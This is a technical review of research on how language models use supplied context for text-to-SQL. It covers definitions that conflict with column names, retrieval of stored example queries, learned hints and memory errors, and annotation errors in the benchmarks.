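Some rules are simple enough for a program to check. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had a model turn each CL-bench context into a structured list of rules and write small programs to test the answers against it. Scores rose from 15.4% to 21.4% for Kimi K2.5, from 16.1% to 21.2% for GLM-5 and from 15.0% to 17.7% for DeepSeek V3.2. The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, gained only half a point. All four models did worse with this method on tasks that involve working out laws from data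 or operating in a simulation, perhaps because those contexts contain fewer ready-made rules to list.

General instructions can also help. The method in *Ask Before You Answer* has a model turn the request into specific questions before answering, which raised the average success rate on CL-bench Life from 14.6% to 21.0%. With GPT-6-Luna, fixed instructions, such as to include every item that qualifies and account for later corrections, raised the share of requirements met by 3.8 points, and questions written for each task added another 1.6. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a general list helped much less than one made for the task. Which works better may depend on whether a test's rules are specific to each context or are what most users would expect.

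In EntSQL, giving Claude Code hints instead of documents raised its accuracy on database questions from 15.9% to 21.4%. The hints are in effect lists of rules, written by experts who already knew the correct query. A list that the agent wrote for itself would probably be less accurate and help less, unless checking the query against it caught further mistakes. A company whose questions need long queries may gain more by having an expert write and test the difficult calculations once, so that the model has fewer rules to combine.

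## When supplied definitions conflict with names and prior knowledge

A rule is especially hard to apply when the names in the schema contradict it. Suppose the retailer's `stock` table splits each day's count into two columns:

| store | day | total_stock | free_units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 June | 15 | 65 |
| B | 3 June | 10 | 30 |

A note in the prompt explains that `total_stock` counts only the units reserved for customers and that `free_units` counts the rest. When the manager asks how many units are in stock, a model may still write this:

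```
SELECT SUM(total_stock) FROM stock
WHERE day = (SELECT MAX(day) FROM stock);
```

This query returns 25. The correct one uses `SUM(total_stock + free_units)` and returns 120. Unlike the model that answered 410, this one has the fact it needs in its prompt. But the name `total_stock` matches the manager's words almost exactly, and in most databases a column with that name would hold the total. In the Bayesian account, a strong prior can outweigh a single piece of evidence, such as this one-sentence note.

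The closest controlled tests come from programming and arithmetic, where researchers can change a meaning and check the answer exactly.

### Swapped functions and redefined constants

Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, the name `len` prints a text and `print` measures its length. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a line like this before 1,000 real functions from GitHub. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two versions of the code that followed. One version used the swapped names correctly, and the other was the original code, which the swap had made wrong. Every model gave the wrong version a higher probability, and in OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT families, the gap was generally wider for larger models.

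The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models did so 10 to 18% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were consistently applying the usual meanings.

In a similar task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), models had to redefine π as 462 and give its first digit. The smallest model in every series beat chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance. Larger models had done better than small ones with reversed labels, but those prompts contained dozens of examples instead of one instruction.

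Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended this to 15 constants, various units of measurement and 19 models. They gave each constant a new value, such as −10 for π, or replaced it with another constant, and then counted how often a model gave the answer that would have been right before the change. These are the results for the hardest questions about constants:

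| Llama 3 model | Right before any change | Old answer after an absurd new value | Old answer after a swap with a very different constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 53% | 13% | 20% |
| 70 billion | 80% | 13% | 33% |
| 405 billion | 73% | 27% | 53% |

The smallest model may have fallen back on prior knowledge less often than the others partly because it knew fewer of the answers. That can't explain why the largest model fell back on it more often than the middle one. However, each percentage comes from only 15 questions, so 53% means eight answers.

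The largest model never gave the old answer when asked for the first digit of a constant with an absurd new value. The hardest questions often don't mention the constant. One asks for the Earth's surface area, so the model has to infer that the calculation uses π. That question is also slightly unfair, because redefining a symbol doesn't change the size of the planet, so the usual answer is defensible.

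When Stringli and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers to the hardest questions, the share of cases in which the largest model gave the usual value after a swap rose from 53% to 93%. They suggest that seeing the usual value among the options makes it harder to resist. A misleading column name would be hard to resist for the same reason, since the model always sees it in the schema.

### Newer models

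*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 logic problems. On the problems that redefined an operator, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%. These percentages imply only seven such problems, with one or two mistakes per model. In one problem, writing two letters side by side meant "or" instead of the usual "and", but ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression as if it still meant "and".

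A much larger test comes from Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Their prompts contained a short program and the complete formal rules of its language, a simplified form of C. The model had to work out the final value of every variable. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. Another version replaced the symbols with letters from an ancient script that models have rarely seen. The table shows the percentage of 162 programs that some of the 11 models got right:

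| Model | Usual meanings | Familiar symbols, swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, told to reason step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Most models were much better at applying a new meaning to a symbol that had no existing one. This supports the earlier suggestion, based on reversed labels, that a meaningless column name such as `x7` is easier to explain than a misleading one. In a separate test, most models almost always matched a rule to its description in English, so their main difficulty was applying the rules rather than reading the notation.

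Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the conflict almost perfectly on these short programs. On programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. QwQ's score with swapped meanings on the short programs fell from 71% to 7% when Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a notation that divides each calculation into smaller steps. The successors to all these models may do better, but long queries will probably remain harder than short ones.

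A familiar meaning can also affect a model without changing its answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, defined "doctor" as "forest" and measured how strongly models preferred "forest" to "hospital", a word they normally associate with "doctor". A control prompt gave the same definition to a word with few associations. On average, each of the 11 models preferred the correct word less strongly in prompts like the "doctor" one than in the controls. The effect was larger where the usual association was stronger, except when the new meaning was the word's opposite. A name like `total_stock` is therefore likely to cause a retailer more trouble than a vague one like `amount`.

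### Unclear column names

Research on column names has mostly dealt with names that are hard to understand. Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, collected nine real databases and wrote 503 questions with reference queries. They sorted the table and column names into three levels:

- **Regular** names use whole words or very common abbreviations, such as `ModelYear`.
- **Low** names use abbreviations that an outsider can usually work out, such as `UsrQuery`.
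- **Least** natural names need documentation, such as `COGM_Act`.

They then rewrote every schema at each level and tested five models. Replacing whole words or readable abbreviations with the least natural names reduced the share of needed tables and columns that the models included in their queries by about 20%. The difference between whole words and readable abbreviations was much smaller. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the strongest models, gained little on average when whole words replaced the original names, but they did gain on databases whose original names were obscure.

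The effect may be larger in company databases than the usual test sets suggest. According to *SQLMorph* (2026), roughly 80% of the names in BIRD's development databases are natural, whereas company databases often use abbreviations and specialist terms. Descriptions can partly make up for such names. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) cites a study in which descriptions raised accuracy by over 20% on columns with uninformative names.

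None of this covers the `total_stock` problem. Luoma and Kumar assumed that every name describes its column's contents in some form. Their scale measures only how readable the name is, so it would put `total_stock` in the best category.

### Moving a query to a different schema

Names can also mislead a model when it adapts a query from one database to another. In *How Far Can They Map?*, Daviran and Rafiei analysed more than 100,000 attempts by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to adapt queries from Spider and BIRD in this way. The models had to keep each query's structure and replace its tables, columns and values. For example, a count of students per school could become a count of employees per department.

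Failures were more common when more of the original columns lacked a counterpart with a compatible data type. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between the number of these columns and success was between −0.27 and −0.31, depending on the test set and the measure of success. Longer queries also failed more often. Success was more likely when each original table had at least one plausible counterpart, but too many candidates made the choice harder. The correlations are moderate, and even −0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the results.

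The models also changed the structure of the query in 13 to 33% of cases, depending on the model and test set. They did this more often when columns were missing, perhaps because the new database could support only a simpler query.

Columns with compatible types can have different meanings. Suppose another retailer has a `total_stock` column that does hold the total. A query that sums that column would run unchanged on this retailer's table and return 25. Daviran and Rafiei's test of meaning would probably accept the query, because it compares the query with a question generated from the query itself, not with a company's definitions.

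### When the supplied text is wrong

Researchers have studied the same kind of conflict with facts, where a document contradicts what a model remembers from training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues began this work with *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), and *ClashEval* (2024) describes the conflict as a tug-of-war between a model's prior and external evidence. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) uses a measure that goes back to Longpre and colleagues:

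memorization ratio = answers from memory / (answers from memory + answers from the document)

If a model answers 100 such questions and relies on memory for 30, the document for 60 and neither for 10, the ratio is 30/(30 + 60), or one-third. A low ratio is good only if the document is right. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* therefore compares the ratio for questions where the model's memory is correct with the ratio for questions where it is wrong. An ideal model would rely on memory in the first case and on the document in the second.

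The retailer's note could also be wrong. If `total_stock` has included every unit since March but nobody updated the note, a model that follows the note would count the free units twice.

Suppose that whenever a note and a name disagree, one of them is right, and that the note is right with probability p. A model that always follows the note is right with probability p. A model that sometimes rejects notes does better only if

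(1 − p) × share of wrong notes rejected > p × share of right notes rejected

If p is 0.9, the model must reject wrong notes more than nine times as often as right ones. Ignoring notes at random makes the results worse. The audits of BIRD found 7 to 10% of its hints missing or incorrect, so 0.9 seems reasonable for hints in general. It may be too high for notes that contradict a clear name, since the contradiction is itself a reason to doubt the note.

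The case for following the supplied text is stronger for a company's columns than for public facts. The boiling point of water may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, which is good reason to discount a document that gets it wrong. But that data probably contains nothing about this retailer's `total_stock` column, so without a supplied definition the model can only infer the column's meaning from its name.

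A small query can sometimes show whether the column name or the supplied note is more believable. On 3 June, store A has 15 units in `total_stock` and 65 in `free_units`. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the note is more believable here. If the data fit both readings, the model can flag the conflict for the user to resolve.

How a test should score a model also depends on whether the supplied text is meant to be authoritative. In Thota and colleagues' test, one problem described a NAND gate, a standard electronic component, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate works. Claude rejected this description and used the standard one, and the test scored this as a mistake. Claude's answer would have been correct if the text had been a circuit manual with a misprint.

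### Warnings, examples and training

The retailer could add an explicit warning to the note: "Despite its name, `total_stock` is *not* the total." This is easy to do, but the experiments give little reason to rely on it alone. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 hints over several rounds of dialogue but couldn't lead them to the correct code. Stringli and colleagues found that different ways of prompting changed how often models gave the old answer but didn't eliminate the problem.

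Telling a model to reason step by step didn't help with swapped meanings either. GPT-4o mini's score on the short programs fell from 6% to 2% with this instruction, although the same instruction raised its score from 26% to 78% when the symbols had their usual meanings.

Examples that use a new definition may work better than warnings. When Mishra and colleagues paired category names with the wrong definitions, Mistral-7B mostly followed the names until the demonstrations also used the new meanings. But examples can also weaken a definition. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gave models a new meaning for a word along with a sentence that used a word oddly, such as "The letter eats crumbs". An odd sentence that supported a different meaning could override the stated definition, while ordinary sentences had little influence. A stored query that uses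 `total_stock` in a third sense might override the note in the same way, so the retailer should check its examples whenever it changes a definition.

Training can teach a model to give more weight to definitions. Zhu and Choi showed this by training a model to check each query against its hints. General training in reasoning helps less reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, which have both had such training, did well with swapped symbols, but a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 88% with the usual meanings and 2% with swapped ones.

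### Changing the names

Renaming the column removes the conflict, so the model no longer has to resist a familiar meaning. Changing the table itself could break the retailer's existing reports, but a view avoids this. A view is a stored query that people and programs can use like a table:

```
CREATE VIEW stock_for_questions AS
SELECT store, day,
       total_stock AS reserved_units, free_units
FROM stock;
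```

The model reads only the view, while older software still uses `stock`. Luoma and Kumar recommend such views for databases with obscure names. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) gives an example from a database of chemical compounds, where a vaguely named column, `label`, records whether a molecule causes cancer. A model's query about carcinogenic compounds was wrong with the original names and correct after the column was renamed `carcinogenic_flag` and its table also got a clearer name.

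Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EGREFINE*, automated the process:

1. A language model picks out columns whose names could cause confusion.
2. It proposes three new names for each, based on the neighbouring columns and sample values.
3. Two text-to-SQL systems answer questions that need the column, once with each name.
4. The method adopts a new name only if it raises their average accuracy by at least five percentage points, and then creates the views.

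The researchers tested this on 2,853 questions about databases whose column names had been shortened, with Qwen3.5-27B as the model. C3 and DIN-SQL were the two systems that chose the names. The table shows execution accuracy:

| Column names | C3 | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% | 80.4% | 63.8% |
| Shortened | 70.9% | 76.7% | 59.6% |
| Replaced with the model's first suggestion | 72.3% | 75.9% | 57.2% |
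| Replaced only after testing | 73.4% | 79.2% | 60.2% |

Without the testing in step 3, renaming made two of the three systems less accurate than with the shortened names. A new name can sound clear and still suggest the wrong column for some questions. With testing, all three systems improved, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The gains also depended on which systems were used for the testing. When DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL chose the names, MAC-SQL's gain rose from 0.6 to 3.6 points, and C3 gained 4.5 points although it no longer took part in the choice.

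The gains were smaller on BIRD, where most names are already clear. On a set of complex company databases, the method made no changes, because writing the SQL was a bigger problem than understanding the names.

These tests used unclear names, so they don't measure how much a company would gain by replacing a clear but false one. The gain could well be larger, because models did much worse with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones. But Wang and colleagues' method needs a set of questions with correct queries, and its suggestions come from the data and the existing names. It can't tell from the values 15 and 10 that they are reserved units, so someone at the retailer still has to supply that fact.

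## Whether stored example queries carry over to new questions

Most companies have many example queries because their analysts have been writing them for years. Each query applies definitions that may not be written down anywhere else. But a new question is rarely identical to an old one, so past queries help only if a model can apply what they show to a different question.

### How software chooses examples

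A company may have thousands of past queries and room for only a few in each prompt. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, compared several ways of choosing them:

- **Question similarity** picks the stored questions whose vectors are closest to the new question's.
- **Masked question similarity** first blanks out table names, column names and values. "How many units does store A have?" and "How many patients does ward 3 have?" then look almost the same.
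- **DAIL selection**, their own method, also uses the structure of the query. A model drafts a query for the new question, and the software keeps only stored queries that resemble the draft. It then ranks these by masked question similarity.

They gave GPT-4 five examples per question on Spider and measured how often its query returned the right result and how often it used the same SQL keywords as the reference query:

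| Examples | Right result | Same keywords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 22.1% |
| Chosen at random | 79.5% | 51.6% |
| Question similarity | 79.9% | 58.2% |
| Masked question similarity | 82.0% | 66.8% |
| DAIL selection | 82.4% | 71.9% |

Randomly chosen examples produced most of the gain in correct results, and careful selection added about 3 points. The examples changed the form of GPT-4's queries much more than their correctness. They all came from databases other than the one in the question, so they could show GPT-4 how to write a query but not what a column in that database meant.

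### What past queries of the same database add

Past queries of the same database can show a convention that its schema doesn't state. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football database that stores the 2016 season as "2015/2016". A past query that filters on this value shows the model how to write the season in a new query.

BIRD's development queries served as the history for 1,393 new questions created to depend on it. Without that history, five general-purpose models answered only 16 to 34% of the questions correctly. DAIL-SQL scored 38.8% with DAIL selection, slightly worse than with masked question similarity alone (40.8%). DAIL selection also filters stored queries by how closely their structure matches a draft query. The draft usually lacked the local convention, so the filter removed the stored queries that would have supplied it.

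Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting stored queries into parts, such as a formula, a filter or a join. A language model described each part in words, and the software searched these descriptions. This raised DAIL-SQL's score to 51.3%, but OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system, gained only 1.8 points. A company would probably see smaller benefits, because a language model had built the test questions from parts of the stored queries, which therefore always contained something relevant.

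Query logs can also help when a company has no documentation. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that uses logs to learn how tables join and which columns hold which business concepts. It reports that 95.7% of the system's queries ran, but this figure doesn't measure how many were correct.

Stored queries can also conflict with each other. In one BIRD-History failure, on a question about the strongest superheroes, the search found one stored query that returned every hero tied for first place and another that returned just one hero. The model followed the second and got the answer wrong.

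### When approved queries disagree

The retailer could easily have the same problem. Suppose one analyst's stock query uses the latest day in the whole table and another's uses the latest count for each store. The queries return different results only when a store's count is late, so a reviewer would probably approve both.

In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements at Google. A context bank is a stored collection of approved example queries and definitions that software uses to fill prompts. Reviewers normally check whether each query answers its own question, so they don't notice when two approved queries contradict each other.

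The researchers split each query into decisions, such as what to count, which rows to keep, which tables to join and whether to return ties. They then compared the decisions in two queries. A decision agrees if both queries make it with the same SQL. It conflicts if they make it differently for no reason given in the questions. It is unrelated if only one query makes it, or if each question names its own value, such as a different county. The score for each category is its share of all the distinct decisions in the two queries:

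| Pair of questions | Agree | Conflict | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools in Amador, or in Alameda, with certain grades | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Accounts in Tabor, or in Prague, that are eligible for loans | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Units in stock, in total or at store B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first two pairs come from BIRD, and the third applies the method to the two analysts' stock queries. Both stock queries add up `units`, but they choose the latest day differently, and only one filters by store.

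In the loan pair, one query treats an account as eligible if its record has the type "OWNER". The other joins the table of loans, so it counts only accounts that already have a loan. Both queries run and have passed review, but a model given both gets two different definitions of "eligible for loans".

BIRD's development set alone has more than 100,000 pairs of queries on the same database, too many to check with a leading model every time. Li and colleagues therefore had two language models label a sample and trained a smaller model on the labels they agreed on. It flagged these shares of the pairs in which at least a tenth of the decisions overlapped:

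| Collection | Queries | Overlapping pairs flagged as conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Spider training set (part) | 3,001 | 0.8% |
| BIRD development set | 1,534 | 5.1% |
| BIRD training set | 6,980 | 5.3% |
| LiveSQLBench | 270 | 18.7% |

Within BIRD, the rate ranged from 1.0% in a student club's database to 22.2% in the financial database that contains the loan queries. True contradictions are much rarer than these rates suggest. Of the 252 possible conflicts the researchers examined in one database, using a slightly lower threshold, only 4 were pairs of questions asking for the same thing, and the rest were different questions with similar queries.

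### What consistent examples are worth

To measure the effect of disagreement, Li and colleagues collected 84 pairs of BIRD queries that followed different conventions, although both were defensible. For example, "how many users" earned a badge could mean the number of people or the number of awards, since one person can earn the same badge twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 120 questions from these pairs. Its prompt contained about 17 examples from other pairs, each from a different database. It also answered 151 counting questions that belonged to none of the pairs:

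| Examples in the prompt | Questions from the pairs | Other counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same convention as the reference answer | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| A mixture | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| None | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| The opposite convention | 53.3% | 40.4% |

On the questions from the pairs, examples with the right convention beat examples with the opposite one by 13.3 points. A mixture of the two did barely better than no examples on these questions, and slightly worse than no examples on the other counting questions.

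Matching examples helped mostly when the reference answer went against the model's habits. The researchers had a list of preferred conventions, such as counting each person once. When the reference answer followed this list, Gemini was right 68.3% of the time without examples and 70% with matching ones. When it followed the other convention, matching examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 63.3%. Each half had only 60 questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a company should store examples of its unusual conventions first.

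Another test shows that adding approved queries can make a bank worse. Li and colleagues built a bank of 75 consistent queries and gradually added 75 that followed the opposite convention. They gave each model the eight stored queries most similar to each question. Gemini's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 58.1%, almost the same as without any examples (57.3%). Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 70.7% to 54.1%, still somewhat above its accuracy without examples (49.2%).

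Clearer questions can avoid much of this problem. On a separate set of 470 questions, consistent examples beat mixed ones by 12.1 points when the wording didn't specify which convention to use, but by only 0.8 points when it did.

The researchers also cleaned BIRD's training set by removing 1,332 of its 6,980 queries, then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rest. It scored 2.6 points higher on average than a model fine-tuned on a random selection of the same size. This result is weak evidence about consistency, because most of the removed queries were wrong.

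### How far the benefit reaches

Li and colleagues used the same scores to test how well a bank helps with new questions. They started with a cleaned bank of 1,501 queries from 14 databases and had language models rewrite some of its questions so that a chosen share of the logic was new. They used the trained scorer to check each question's distance from the bank, then selected questions so that models without the bank did about equally well at every distance.

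They tested the bank in two ways. Gemini and Claude received the three stored queries that shared the most words with the question. Two smaller models were instead fine-tuned on the whole bank until they could reproduce nearly all of it, and then answered without examples. The table shows the gain in percentage points:

| New logic in the question | Gemini 3.8 Flash, with examples | Claude Sonnet 5, with examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned |
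|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reworded only) | +22.2 | +20.9 | +38.0 | +26.2 |
| About a quarter | +12.0 | +13.5 | +15.5 | +7.5 |
| About half | +10.5 | +7.5 | +9.0 | −15.0 |
| About three quarters | +3.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| A database outside the bank | +3.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 | −12.0 |

The baseline for Qwen is the same model fine-tuned on queries from other databases, which separates knowledge of this bank from general practice at writing queries. The baseline for Gemma is the model before fine-tuning.

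The benefit had largely disappeared once three quarters of the logic was new, whether the bank was in the prompt or in the weights. Gemma even lost accuracy on questions further from the bank. The heavy training probably caused that loss, because Gemma kept its accuracy on outside databases when it was trained more gently.

Some of this decline would occur even if a model used its examples perfectly. Suppose a query needs four decisions and a model without the bank gets each one right 93.4% of the time. It will get all four right 76% of the time (0.934⁴), which is close to the scores of Gemini and Claude without examples. If examples guaranteed every decision they covered, the gains would be:

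| Decisions covered | Chance of a right query | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 24 |
| 3 of 4 | 93% | 17 |
| 2 of 4 | 87% | 11 |
| 1 of 4 | 81% | 5 |

The measured gains are a little smaller and shrink in much the same way. Most of the decline may come from questions that need conventions none of the bank's queries use. The search may also have missed relevant queries, because it only compared words.

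Only 100 questions had three quarters new logic, and Gemini and Claude were tested on questions they had helped write. In a second version of the test, based on Spider, retrieval also helped less as questions became less similar to the stored examples, though the pattern was less regular.

These experiments also provide evidence in the dispute over what examples teach. On the counting questions outside the pairs, Gemini's accuracy differed by almost 30 points depending on which convention the examples from other databases followed. Copying from similar examples can't easily explain this, so the model evidently learned a rule for counting and applied it elsewhere.

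Gemini could already count both ways, so the examples may only have indicated which one to use. An unfamiliar rule, such as leaving out goods with code 7 on Fridays, would be a harder test of learning. Either kind of convention can carry over to a very different question, but only if that question requires the same decision.

### Turning past errors into hints

A written hint can state a convention that a model might not infer from examples. TAHOE, the system that keeps a store of such hints, learns them from questions with known answers:

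1. The model writes four queries for a question.
2. If some are wrong, a language model compares them with the reference query and isolates each difference.
3. It writes or revises a hint for each difference, and the model tries again, for up to three rounds.
4. The system keeps the hints if all four queries are now right, or at least more of them than before.

For example, in a database of website visits, the column `USER_ID` is almost always empty. TAHOE learned to identify visitors by `USER_PSEUDO_ID` instead.

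Chen and colleagues had TAHOE learn from 113 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, which produced 11 hints about syntax and 37 about meaning. They then tested GPT-5.5 on the same questions and on 434 others. As a comparison, they also gave it the three most similar of the 113 stored queries:

| Material in the prompt | The 113 questions it learned from | The 434 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| No hints or examples | 61.95% | 56.16% |
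| Three similar stored queries | not tested | 55.30% |
| Hints | 79.42% | 58.06% |

The hints added 17.5 points on the questions they came from but only 1.9 on the others. The syntax hints carried over much better. On the other questions, the share of queries that were valid SQL, after any automatic repairs, rose from 90.2% to 99.1%. A rule about quotation marks applies to almost every Snowflake query, but a rule about `USER_PSEUDO_ID` helps with only one database.

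TAHOE also records how often each hint helped or misled the model. With these records and the same hints, accuracy on the 113 questions rose from 69.0% to 79.4%. But the records came from those same questions, so they may help less on new ones.

Corrections can carry over better within one database. In *MIRA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) stored corrections of the wrong queries written for about a quarter of the questions on each of 14 databases. GPT-5 then used these corrections to revise queries that three other systems had written for the remaining questions. It repaired 261 of the 655 wrong queries and spoiled 18 of the 1,130 right ones, raising accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from GPT-5 itself, since the study doesn't report how many queries it would have repaired without the stored corrections.

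MIRA stores each repair separately and checks whether it fits the new query. For example, a past correction might have removed duplicate customers and restricted the results to active ones, when a new query needs only the first change. In a test on 371 queries, storing whole corrections instead reduced the number of repairs from 42 to 29 and raised the number of spoiled queries from 3 to 10. Storing separate repairs without the check spoiled 14 queries.

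### When the stored lesson is wrong

A lesson can be correct for one question and wrong for the next. If a manager corrects an answer from 410 to 120, a model might write the hint "Always use the latest day in `stock`." This hint gives the right answer to the manager's question but a wrong answer to "How many units did we have on 1 June?" *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (2026) also reports the opposite problem, that lessons a language model writes without further guidance are often too specific to one query to help with later ones.

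User approval is also an unreliable check. Under TAHOE's design for everyday use, which Chen and colleagues haven't tested, the system would treat as correct any query that a user accepts. If a manager accepted the figure of 410, the system would learn to add up the days.

A wrong lesson in the store can lead to more errors of the same kind. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. At the retailer, a model that follows the bad hint about the latest day would write more queries with the same fault. If the system then drew new lessons from those queries, the error could return even after someone deleted the original hint.

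Repeated rewriting can also spoil good lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models merge experiences that don't belong together and make their lessons too general. In one case, an agent became worse at the problems its lessons had come from.

Wang and colleagues suggest storing records of what the model did and how it turned out, then writing guidance from them for each new task. In their tests, this solved more new tasks than the other ways of storing experience and cost the least to run. A wrong record can still mislead the model, but the retailer could delete it without finding every hint derived from it.

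## How far the test results can be trusted

A text-to-SQL test counts a model's query as a failure when its result differs from that of the reference query. Often the model is at fault, but sometimes the reference query is wrong or the question has a second reasonable reading. If such cases are common, both the low scores on company data and the measured benefits of added context could be misleading.

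### Mistakes in the reference queries

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, reviewed 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public. Their team worked in three steps:

1. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries on each database and reported any problems with the question, hint or reference query.
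2. Two researchers independently checked every example that the agent had flagged, and all four members of the team discussed any disagreements.
3. The team looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, it also added errors from an earlier audit by Arcwise.

They found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%). Some examples had more than one kind:

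| Kind of error | Example | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The query swaps longitude and latitude | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | An event's budget is spread over several rows, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The background knowledge is wrong | A hint equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
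| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

The most common mistake was misreading the data, which models also often do. The budget error is the opposite of the 410 error in the stock example, because here the rows *should* be added up. BIRD's documentation for another database describes a column as "unuseful", although the column distinguishes schools from school districts. Five reference queries about schools left it out.

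The Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries in October 2025. Jin and Zhu reviewed an earlier version, so the current error rate may be lower.

### Scores before and after correction

A faulty test example doesn't always change a model's grade. Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 8 percentage points.

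CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh. The original ranking on these 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but at only 0.32 with the corrected ranking. With so few questions, a difference of two or three answers can move a system several places, so the corrected order is uncertain too.

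The researchers had changed only the reference query for 12 of the answers that CHESS now got right. In 11 of these cases, CHESS's original query already agreed with the new reference. The researchers had also changed the question or hint for another 14, so part of the improvement may come from clearer instructions.

### The case that real schemas defeat models

Many researchers cite falling scores as evidence that models can't handle real company data. *Chatting With Your Data* contrasts accuracy above 80% on Spider and BIRD with a sharp drop on company schemas, and attributes the drop to implicit business knowledge and irregular schemas. When Lei and colleagues introduced Spider 2.0, their agent solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

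That gap has since closed. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow had reached 96.7% by 24 September 2026. The best score on BIRD, which has much smaller schemas, was 82.4% on the same date.

Spider 2.0-Snow resembles a private company's data less than its size suggests. Two-thirds of its questions use public BigQuery datasets, and another quarter use sample databases that tutorials and textbooks describe. Lei and colleagues also published the expected results in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems. A developer can therefore keep adjusting a system until its answers match the published results, including any that are wrong.

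In *BEAVER*, Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) built a test from three private data warehouses, which are large databases that organisations use for analysis. They collected 254 real queries, then used GPT-5.2 to combine patterns from these into 8,874 more, which experts checked. The best result in the current version of the paper is 11.4%, from a system called ReFoRCE with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same system scored 10.8% with GPT-5.2. *NIFT-SQL*, published in November 2026, still cites the GPT-5.2 figure as the state of the art, so there may be no published results for the much stronger models released since.

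*Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on all three tests. With the DAIL-SQL method, the model scored 78.7% on Spider, 50.7% on BIRD and 5.0% on BEAVER, so differences between models don't explain the drop on BEAVER.

But missing business knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause either. BEAVER separates questions that need such knowledge from questions that need complicated SQL. These are ReFoRCE's average scores over seven models:

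| Type of question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple query, business knowledge needed | 32.0% |
| Complex query, no business knowledge needed | 7.2% |
| Complex query, business knowledge needed | 5.4% |

A model could often look up the knowledge it needs, such as the code for a building, but a fact like the meaning of `units` would be harder to find. When the researchers supplied the right tables, columns and joins, ReFoRCE's average over all questions rose from 9.5% to 18.9%. Adding the relevant facts and a breakdown of the query into smaller steps raised it to 25.9%.

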